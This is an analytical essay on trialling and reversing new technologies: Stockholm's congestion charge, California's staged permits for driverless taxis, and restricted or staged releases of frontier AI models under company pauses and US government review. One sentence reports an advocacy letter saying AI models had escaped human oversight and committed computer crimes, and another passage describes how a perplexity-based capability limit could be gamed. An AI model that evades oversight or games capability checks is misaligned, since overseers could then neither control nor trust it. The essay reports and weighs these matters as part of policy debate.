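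In *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*, Macintosh (2026) views the early results more favourably and argues that American legal barriers harm infertile patients and the children they might have had. She may be right about the benefit, but the pilot study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the women would have become pregnant anyway. Clinics that already sell the treatment have little reason to run a trial that might show it does not work.

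## Stockholm's congestion charge: a trial followed by a vote

From 3 January to 31 July 2006, most drivers had to pay to cross into or out of central Stockholm on weekdays. The charge then stopped, and on 17 September the city's residents voted on whether to bring it back. They had already lived with the charge, whereas Cambridge and the British Parliament had made their decisions before anyone used the technology. The charge was also an attempt to partly undo cities' dependence on cars, which had developed over decades, mostly without a vote.

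### A broken promise and an end date

Stockholm has a lot of water and little room for new roads. Before the charge, a trip on the main roads to and within the centre typically took three times as long as on an empty road, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014). Jonas Eliasson, a transport researcher in Stockholm, chaired the expert group that evaluated the trial.

Economists had long recommended charging drivers, but few voters liked the idea. Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democrats, led by Annika Billström, promised not to introduce a charge in the next term. They won, but the national party needed the Greens' support to govern. In return, the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of the charge in Stockholm.

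Opponents wanted a referendum before the trial, and a motorists' association collected 32,047 signatures for one. In April 2003 the city council decided to hold the vote after the trial. According to a proposal that the city government put to the council (Stockholms stad, 2005), the opposition called a prior vote a democratic minimum and pointed out that Swedes had not tested the euro before voting on it. But a road charge is much easier to withdraw after seven months than a currency, so a trial made more sense for the charge.

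The Greens had wanted the trial to last several years, but it became much shorter, mainly because of legal complaints about how the authorities had bought the equipment (*The Stockholm congestion charging system*). The law allowed the tax only until 31 July 2006.

The trial's end date was a sunset clause, which meant that supporters needed a majority to continue the charge, rather than opponents needing one to repeal it. Such a clause is weaker if legislators can renew the measure while it is still running. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an end date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006 while they were still in force. Stockholm's charge, by contrast, stopped for a year.

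### Effects on traffic

Drivers paid at 18 points around the inner city. Each crossing cost 10 to 20 kronor (about €1 to €2), depending on the time of day, with a maximum of 60 kronor a day. Nights and weekends were free. The Essinge bypass, the motorway past the centre, was also free because surrounding municipalities strongly opposed a charge there.

Planners had aimed to cut rush-hour traffic into and out of the inner city by 10% to 15%. In June, the city's first evaluation, *Fakta och resultat från Stockholmsförsöket* (Stockholms stad, 2006), reported a fall of about 22% during charging hours, or nearly 100,000 crossings a day. The city published an updated version in August, a month before the vote. Queuing time on the approach roads had fallen by a third in the morning rush and by half in the afternoon, while traffic on the Essinge bypass had risen by only 4% to 5%. The trial also added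 buses and trains several months before the charge began, but the added services had produced no measurable fall in car traffic.

The evaluators admitted that some of their comparisons were weak. They had expected the charge to start in autumn 2005, so they collected some of their earlier data in autumn 2004. When the start was delayed to January 2006, it was too late to collect data for the previous spring. Petrol prices had also risen, and a new bypass had opened.

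The end of the trial provided better evidence of the charge's effect. Traffic rebounded at once, though it stayed 5% to 10% below its 2005 level, probably because some drivers had formed new habits. When the charge returned in August 2007, traffic fell again to about its trial level. Petrol prices and a new road cannot explain changes that coincided so closely with the charge ending and returning.

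Evaluations disagreed about whether the charge was worth its cost. The city's evaluators thought it was, but *The Stockholm toll*, a separate economic evaluation, found that costs exceeded benefits by more than a billion kronor a year. The costs included 730 million for implementation and 580 million for extra public transport, so the result depends heavily on how much of that spending the charge required.

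### The votes that counted

In the city of Stockholm, 53% of valid votes were in favour of the charge. Fourteen neighbouring municipalities held their own referendums, and all of them voted no, by 60% to 40% overall. Across the city and these municipalities combined, 52.5% of votes were against the charge.

Eliasson warns that this total is skewed, because the only municipalities that held votes were those with centre-right majorities where polls showed opposition to the charge. To reverse the result, yes votes would have had to lead by about 39,000 across the other municipalities. He also notes that people living inside the charging zone paid much more on average than those outside it and saved less time, so city voters were not simply making commuters pay. Still, the decision affected tens of thousands of commuters who had no binding vote on it.

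The centre-right parties had demanded that votes from the whole region count. The Social Democrats and their allies, who ran the city, refused, and the county council rejected a county-wide referendum, as Stockholms stad recorded. The centre-right won both the national and city elections on the day of the referendum, so it could have acted on its demand. Instead, its leaders announced two weeks later that they would bring back the charge. All the parties had promised to respect the city's result, although it was legally only advisory and the national parliament had the final decision.

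The new government changed the use of the revenue that voters had approved. According to the ballot paper, reproduced in Stockholms stad (2006), the revenue would pay for public transport and roads. The bill to restore the charge, Regeringen's *Införande av trängselskatt i Stockholm* (2007), directed it to roads. Green and Left councillors had already protested against this plan, according to the city council's minutes (Stockholms kommunfullmäktige, 2006). Fourteen municipalities opposed the bill, and an administrative appeal court said a permanent charge needed a more thorough evaluation first.

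### Why support rose

*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compared six surveys of how people would vote on the charge. The table leaves out undecided respondents and adds the referendum result.

| Date | Charge in force | Area | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | No | County | 43% |
| 2005 | No | County | 34% |
| April 2006 | Yes | County | 53% |
| September 2006 (referendum) | No | City | 53% |
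| December 2007 | Yes | City | 65% |
| 2010 | Yes | City | 67% |
| 2011 | Yes | Urban core of county | 68% |

Support was only about three points higher in the city than in the whole county, so the difference in survey areas explains little of the change.

Seeing the queues shrink did less to raise public support than is usually thought, according to an analysis by Eliasson. An earlier paper by Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, *The Stockholm congestion charging trial 2006*, had called the visible gains in travel time "pivotal". The later analysis found that more people believed in the charge's benefits once it began, but the increase was too small to explain a 19-point rise in support. By 2010 that belief had fallen back to about its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Support more than tripled from its lowest point even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion.

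This last result is not decisive, because each survey sampled different people. In 2011 more respondents thought the charge had no effect than in any earlier survey. Some of them may have been supporters who had forgotten the old queues or had moved to Stockholm since then. They would have raised support among those who saw no effect, even if none of that group's original members had changed their minds.

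People may also have lost less than they feared. Opponents had predicted packed trains, jammed ring roads and technical failures, but most of this did not happen. Drivers adapted so easily that they hardly noticed. Their survey answers implied that traffic had fallen by 5% to 10%, while private car trips across the boundary had fallen by about 30%. This could help explain why support among the people who paid most often rose from 15% to 53%. It explains less well why support changed similarly among people without cars, who had never expected to pay.

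A third possibility is that people resist change in either direction, so they first opposed the charge and then opposed removing it. Eliasson prefers a broader explanation, that the charge began as a moral dispute about cars and a broken promise, and became an ordinary technical question once voters had approved it and all parties accepted it. That fits the rise in support after the referendum better than the rise during the trial, when the dispute was still going on.

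Experience with the charge clearly affected support for it in some way. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (2014) compared Stockholm with two other cities and found that attitudes had been similar before Stockholm's charge began. Afterwards, support was much higher in Stockholm, even allowing for other differences.

### Telling a trial from a fait accompli

People came to see the charge more favorably after living with it, and a fait accompli can gain acceptance in the same way. Many then forgot that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive about the charge that year, but when asked in 2007 about 2006, only 13% said so. A government could therefore impose almost any tolerable policy, wait for opinion to shift, and cite the polls as justification. Eliasson asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to override voters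 because the voters will approve later. He quotes his colleague Karin Brundell-Freij, who worries that planners will take the fact that preferences can change as permission to shape them.

The trial's end date is the best reason to think Stockholm's vote was different. By polling day the charge had been off for nearly seven weeks, so anyone who preferred to leave things alone had a reason to vote no. If people had supported the charge only because they were used to it, support should have fallen back towards its 2005 level. The April survey implies support of about 56% in the city, and the charge won 53% of the vote in September. Seven weeks is too short to rule out habit, but most of the new support remained after the charge ended. The later polls are weaker evidence of approval because the charge was in force during all of them.

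The trial still made a yes vote easier. The equipment was already in place and the state had paid for it, so restoring the charge in 2006 would cost less than introducing it in 2003 would have.

The published evaluation probably mattered less. The city ran the trial and coordinated the evaluation, and opponents called its publicity badly disguised propaganda. Universities and outside consultants did much of the research, which made the results more credible. But people's beliefs about the charge's effects changed very little, so the reports can't have persuaded many of them directly. The reports may have helped more by limiting what either campaign could plausibly claim.

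The trial's end date and evaluation would have meant little if politicians had been free to ignore the vote. Because the parties had promised to follow the result, city residents could reject the charge. Commuters from other municipalities could not, so for them the charge was much closer to a decision already made.

The September vote is reasonable evidence of informed consent to a permanent charge, because voters knew more about the charge by then. In 2005 they would have been judging predictions, including poor predictions of their own behaviour. But nobody asked Stockholm's residents to agree to the trial that began in January, and a later vote could not give that consent retroactively. The trial needs a different defence, which is that an elected council and parliament approved it, it was short, and it cost a driver at most 60 kronor a day.

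### Edinburgh and Gothenburg

Edinburgh voted on a congestion charge without trying it first. In a postal vote in February 2005, about 74% of voters rejected a proposed charge of £2 a day, and the council dropped the plan. Nobody had to pay a charge that voters had not approved, but the city never found out what effect it would have had.

Stockholm's voters would probably have rejected the charge that year too, since only 34% of those with an opinion supported it. A trial might still not have changed minds in Edinburgh, because Stockholm had unusually good public transport. It already carried more than 60% of the people who travelled to and from the centre by motor vehicle or train.

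Unlike Stockholm, Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, introduced its charge with no end date. The charge began in January 2013 to help pay for a large package of roads and railways. About 57% of the city's voters rejected it in an advisory referendum in September 2014, but politicians kept it because the package depended on the money. Stockholm later came to depend on its own charge in a similar way. The revenue had to help finance a new motorway, part of a ten-year programme worth about €10 billion, so ending the charge would have left a gap in the budget.

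### Differences between a charge and a product

The authorities could switch off Stockholm's charge overnight, and drivers stopped paying. Withdrawing a popular product would take away something its users valued, as happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. If a city allowed such a product for seven months, removed it and then held a vote, many people would vote to get it back, out of attachment as well as judgement.

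The main effects of Stockholm's charge were also visible within weeks, unlike the effect of leaded gasoline on children's IQ.

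## Driverless taxis in California: permits granted in stages

Riders would miss driverless taxis if they were withdrawn, whereas few drivers missed Stockholm's congestion charge. California lets companies introduce driverless taxis only in stages. A company needs separate permits to test its cars, run them with nobody at the wheel, offer them to the public and charge for rides. State officials can suspend or narrow these permits, and between 2023 and 2026 they did so to both leading companies, Cruise (a General Motors subsidiary) and Waymo (owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet).

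### The permit stages

In 2012 California's legislature told the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for self-driving cars. The DMV's rules for testing with a person behind the wheel took effect in September 2014. Rules for driverless testing and public use followed in April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). Companies that carry passengers also need approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses private passenger carriers.

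The DMV revised its stages in April 2026, as its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes. These are the requirements for an ordinary car:

| Stage | Agency | What it allows | Main condition for entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Driving on public roads with a person ready to take over | Insurance or a bond for $5 million |
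| Driverless testing | DMV | Driving with nobody at the wheel | 50,000 miles with a safety driver |
| Deployment | DMV | Use by the public | A further 50,000 miles of driverless testing |
| Passenger service | CPUC | Carrying passengers and, with the fullest permit, charging them | A valid DMV permit and a passenger safety plan |

Applicants must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the car's hardware, software and operation are safe. The DMV may ask outside experts to help review it, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

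The safety case matters because 50,000 test miles can reveal a car that constantly makes mistakes, but can't show that it is as safe as a human driver. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that human drivers in the places where Waymo operates are involved in about one police-reported injury crash every 670,000 miles. A car with ten times that crash rate would still have a 47% chance of completing 50,000 miles without such a crash.

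Until 2026 the DMV also required less reporting from companies once they moved from testing to public deployment. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, noted that companies had to report every crash and every "disengagement", when a car leaves automated mode, during testing but not under a deployment permit. A 2021 federal order filled part of this gap by requiring all such companies to report crashes. The new state rules also require data on mileage, hard braking, system failures and cars that get stuck.

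### The vote of August 2023

By the summer of 2023, Waymo and Cruise could already offer free driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise could also charge for driverless rides in parts of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. On 10 August, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) voted 3–1 to let both companies charge at any time of day (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023).

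Permission to charge mattered even though the cars were already on the streets, because a company loses money on every free ride and has little reason to run a large fleet until it can charge. Waymo then had 250 cars in the city, and Cruise had 300 at night and 100 during the day, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023). Both said they would add cars gradually. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Fortune (2023) that the permit marked "the true beginning of our commercial operations in San Francisco".

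Six days after the vote, City Attorney David Chiu asked the commission to suspend its decision. According to Wind Newspaper's *Full autonomous ride-hailing services coming to San Francisco with state PUC's approval*, he said the cars had interfered with emergency crews, public transport, road workers and traffic, and objected that the permits set no limits on area, hours or fleet size. Protesters had been disabling the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Some disability advocates supported the permits because driverless cars could give them more independence than ordinary ride-hailing.

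Commissioner John Reynolds, who voted for the permits, had worked as a lawyer for Cruise. In the commission's announcement (CPUC, 2023), he acknowledged that officials "do not yet have the data to judge AVs" (autonomous vehicles) against human drivers. That was a good reason to add cars slowly. The commission could have capped each fleet and raised the cap as data came in, but it let the companies decide how fast to expand.

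Chiu's request did not stop paid service. The DMV intervened before the commission did. On 18 August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed.

### The suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

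On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Paid rides had to stop too, because the CPUC requires a valid DMV permit. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so it was back at the first stage. Within days Cruise had stopped driverless operations in the rest of the country.

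The withdrawal took 22 days. By comparison, the EPA's 1973 order to reduce lead in gasoline was in doubt for more than two years while manufacturers fought it in court. Cruise could also have challenged its suspension, but it needed permission to operate, so its cars would have stayed off the road in the meantime and the delay would have hurt the company.

The case also showed how much the DMV relied on companies for information. The DMV said Cruise first showed it a video that ended before the dragging, and that the agency learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said at the time that it had shown the whole video. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report about the crash to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

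It remains unclear whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous overall than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes involving driverless Cruise cars that people would probably or possibly have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. They could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published its mileage and no rule required companies to do so. Cruise never resumed driverless service in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024.

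### The freeway order of November 2026

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, several of its cars drove into active construction zones. The DMV imposed restrictions, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, then gradually resumed them from late July.

The problem came back about three months later. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026, *Fortune*) reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. In a separate incident, it reports, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order changed Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*,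 2026). The public learned of it from an announcement on 17 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, which California could not have required. It continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and to offer rides on city streets, at more than half a million a week across the country. The California bar lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

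This remedy was more precise than the one the DMV had used against Cruise. The April 2026 rules explicitly let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather. A regulator can act sooner if it has options between doing nothing and ending the whole service. In this case the DMV acted within six days, before anyone had been hurt.

The return to freeways in July is less reassuring, because the changes Waymo made after the May incidents did not solve the problem and construction workers were exposed to the same danger again. A stricter process would have required Waymo to show that its fix worked at many real or staged closures, with a safety driver in the car, before its cars returned to freeways without one.

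### Waymo's safety record

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It calculates that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than average human drivers would have been over the same distance. The company chose the method and published the results itself, but it uses federally required crash reports and lists them so others can check its count.

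Eric Teoh and his colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, studied an earlier period and found almost the same percentage.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's analysis, to June 2026 | Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars, all areas | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers, all areas | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 81% lower |
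| Waymo cars, San Francisco | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Human drivers, San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Difference | 90% lower | 76% lower |

The close agreement is partly a coincidence, because the underlying rates are very different. Waymo counts every crash with an alleged injury and compares these with police records of human crashes, which it adjusts upwards because drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They then compared the crashes that met this test with unadjusted police records for the wider urban area.

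Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate in San Francisco is more than five times the 1.27 estimated by Teoh and colleagues. Accounting for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure only to about 1.9, so most of the gap probably comes from the choice of streets and areas. Waymo is right that a car working downtown should not be compared with one in a quiet suburb, but the size of its advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on how it adjusts for location. Waymo's own count of 0.67 is still 47% below the lowest human figure, 1.27, even though that comparison is unfair to the company.

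For crashes of every severity, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. They had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. They also note that nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured. No one died in the crashes they studied, but at human rates 50 million miles would produce only about one fatal crash, so we can conclude little from that. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer "on a limited scale", but that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

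Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who spoke to Sataua, adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles were driven by versions no longer in use. That is a good reason to be cautious about small differences, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one both analyses found.

The safety figures are consistent with the freeway order because both analyses compare Waymo with humans on ordinary streets and exclude freeways from the human figures. They also count only crashes, so they omit cars that enter a construction zone or block a fire engine without hitting anyone. San Francisco's complaints in 2023 were largely about such interference, which can cause serious problems for a city even when a company has an excellent crash record.

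### State permission and local objections

California's process had some democratic authority. Elected legislators ordered the rules, the governor appoints the commissioners, and the agencies took public comments. Greenberg Traurig's *CPUC Approves Full Use of Driverless Robocabs in San Francisco* notes that the vote followed more than five years of regulatory work. OpenAI had to go through far less review before it released ChatGPT.

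But San Francisco, where most of the early problems occurred, could only object. Its role was advisory on the scale proposed by Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, so the state was free to ignore its objections. California cities license taxis, while the state licenses ride-hailing companies such as Uber and also took charge of driverless services. Because of how state law classified driverless cars, the city had no control over them, even though they did the work of taxis on its streets. In Stockholm, by contrast, city residents decided and commuters from the suburbs had no binding vote.

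There are good arguments for state control. Trips cross city boundaries, and a company could hardly operate if every town in the Bay Area set its own technical standards. A city might also refuse driverless taxis to protect existing taxi firms. San Francisco held no referendum, so it isn't clear that its officials spoke for most residents.

These arguments support a single safety standard better than they support state control over everything. The state could judge whether the cars drive safely while a city decides how many may operate downtown at rush hour, or which streets near fire stations they must avoid. In 2024 State Senator Dave Cortese proposed a bill to give cities some authority over driverless services, but it did not become law. The 2026 rules give local emergency officials a narrower power to order driverless cars out of an emergency zone, and companies must direct their cars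 to leave within two minutes. This addresses one of the city's complaints from 2023 but does not let the city limit the service at other times.

### Reversal at half a million rides a week

Driverless taxis still cause little of the lock-in that private cars caused. Waymo owns its cars and can stop them remotely. Riders have not bought a vehicle or moved house to use the service, and most can call a car with a human driver instead. The bar on freeway trips made some journeys longer but left nobody without transport.

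A full suspension would be harder now than when Cruise lost its permits. Cruise had a few hundred cars in San Francisco, and its riders could still use Waymo. Waymo now operates in 15 American cities, and more customers would oppose a suspension, with more determination. Some of them, such as blind people, may have come to rely on the service.

The service's safety record is also a legitimate reason to hesitate before withdrawing it. If riders went back to human-driven cars and travelled the same distance, there would be roughly one to three more injury crashes per million miles, depending on which analysis is right. The increase would be smaller if some riders took a bus or walked instead, or if driverless taxis drive many extra miles empty.

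The choice will narrow further if human drivers leave the trade because they can't compete. A city would then have no quick replacement for a suspended fleet, and the DMV might tolerate a fault it would have punished in 2023. California could reduce this risk by capping each company's share of a city's rides. A cap would be easier to impose before any company exceeds it.

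## Restricted and staged release of advanced AI models

Waymo needs a permit for each step towards a paid taxi service, whereas no American law requires a permit to release an AI model. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone at once, but in 2026 some of the strongest models went first to a few selected organisations. Developers chose this in some cases, and the federal government pressed for it in others.

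### GPT-2 in four sizes

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had tried releasing a model more slowly. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that people might use larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recounts that OpenAI also wanted time to test for bias and to let society adapt.

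The smallest version of GPT-2 had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI published a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, it looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, and the average score rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version to 6.91 for the largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could train the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

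OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse, which helped persuade it to publish the larger versions. But the early releases could provide little evidence of how people would use the last one. The full model was twelve times the size of the first, so people with no use for the small version might still have misused the large one.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages that limited what the model could do, but anyone could download each version, and OpenAI could not take it back. Other developers also did not have to keep to OpenAI's schedule. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates published their own reconstruction of the full model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

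OpenAI and Miles Brundage, its former policy lead, later disagreed about the lessons of GPT-2's staged release. OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety and alignment linked the release to an old belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump, which had led the company to treat models with more caution than their abilities seemed to require. Brundage, who had worked on the release and regards it as an early case of iterative deployment, replied that nobody had based it on that belief. He accepted that publishing everything at once would probably have done no harm, but said nobody knew that beforehand. He worried that OpenAI now wanted overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back.

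Brundage is right that the absence of harm does not show that a precaution was a mistake. His comparison with iterative deployment is less convincing, because OpenAI withheld the stronger versions of GPT-2 while it looked for misuse of the weaker ones, but released ChatGPT to the general public without a limited stage first.

### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic now limits access by user. In early April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software, to only a handful of organisations. It thought no existing safeguards were good enough for wider use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 9 June it released a public version, Claude Fable 5, alongside a new Mythos 5. *Behold Mythos!* explains that the two are the same model with different limits. Fable 5 has safeguards against requests for help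 with hacking or sensitive biology. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic dropped such restrictions from Mythos 5 and reserved it for a small group of partners.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, follow the same plan. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A firm that maintains widely used software can then look for and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model.

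Safeguards that refuse dangerous requests also refuse harmless ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10 in every million biology questions are dangerous, and a filter stops 95% of those but wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. It would refuse about 10,000 harmless questions to stop nine or ten dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, the company has since changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce such mistakes substantially. Even so, a biologist who asks such questions every day is better off with approved access to Mythos.

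### Company pauses and a proposed limit on ability

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further restrictions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had paused general release of new frontier models (the most advanced ones) until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable.

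The 14-day wait deals with a risk that begins before any customer sees the model, because Anthropic uses its models to help build their successors. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that AI models had already escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes. They wanted models to be examined more before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. Two weeks is long enough to run prepared tests, but those tests would miss a fault that appears only after months of use.

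Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

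The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its rivals do not have to wait. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

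On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed instead that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. *The Next Web* reported that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* words that came next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-ten chance would score 10.

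Perplexity is convenient because any long text can serve as the test. But Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For example, a model that gives the correct word a probability of 90% each time has a perplexity of about 1.1. If its developer lowers those probabilities to 50%, the score worsens to 2, but the model may still choose the same word every time.

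An inspector with full access could probably catch that trick. Kaplan's other objection, that the limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, would be harder to answer. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make a model more useful, or more dangerous, without making it better at predicting text. Despite his objections, Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

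### American government review since June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that developers could then ask whether an unreleased model was strong enough to qualify for review. The government would get access to qualifying models for up to 30 days before release. The order described this framework as voluntary and said it did not create a licensing requirement. According to an analysis in Just Security, a mandatory permit would have needed authority from Congress, and the order cited no law granting that authority.

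Ten days later, when Fable 5 had been public for three days, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners using it and Mythos 5. This forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, which it restored on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that it was safe. The government relied on verbal evidence to justify the ban, and there was no report of an expert-led evaluation.

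On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would release GPT-5.6 first to a limited number of organisations vetted by federal officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it did not believe this "should become the long-term default". OpenAI cooperated because it thought this was the best way to get wider access.

Policy groups that seldom agree about regulation described these events similarly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. Cato called it "a licensing system in disguise". The progressive Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* described the framework as voluntary "in name only".

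The recall shows that a government can still refuse a new closed model with little disruption to most people, even when a billion people use AI. Customers could go back to older models, and few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. California took longer to suspend Cruise, 22 days, but it had published its permit conditions, so Cruise, its critics and the city could all see the rules.

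The White House has not published its framework for AI models, which it reportedly finished in early August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who may read it or whether it stops companies from sharing a model with foreign governments. In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the government's approach in June as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules.

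Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, because developers could train a model to pass a published test and detailed questions about hacking might help criminals. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the rules on which models qualify, who decides and how a company can appeal.

A White House accord with six AI companies in late September left more to the companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the signatories voluntarily accepted internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, thought the companies had in effect been told to keep going and police themselves. The White House later gave developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The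 strongest AI bills yet*.

### The MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI proposals

Three proposals in Congress would write government review into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. He had argued in September that Congress must not repeat its past inaction on technology: "We failed on social media (and still are)" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Representative Lori Trahan sponsors the revised FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes from Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican among the sponsors.

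The comparison below follows Hashim and colleagues.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who may stop a release | The government, by refusing approval | The government, if a model is dangerous | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
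| If the government does nothing | The model stays unreleased | The company may release it | The company may release it if it meets federal standards |
| Reported role for the public | None | None | None |

Only the MONITOR Act would make a company wait for the government's permission, as British doctors had to wait for Parliament before offering mitochondrial donation. Under the other two, officials would have to notice a danger and act in time. The SAFE AI Act would give them more chances to notice, because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. The Act would also let the regulator limit how quickly a company's models become more capable, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

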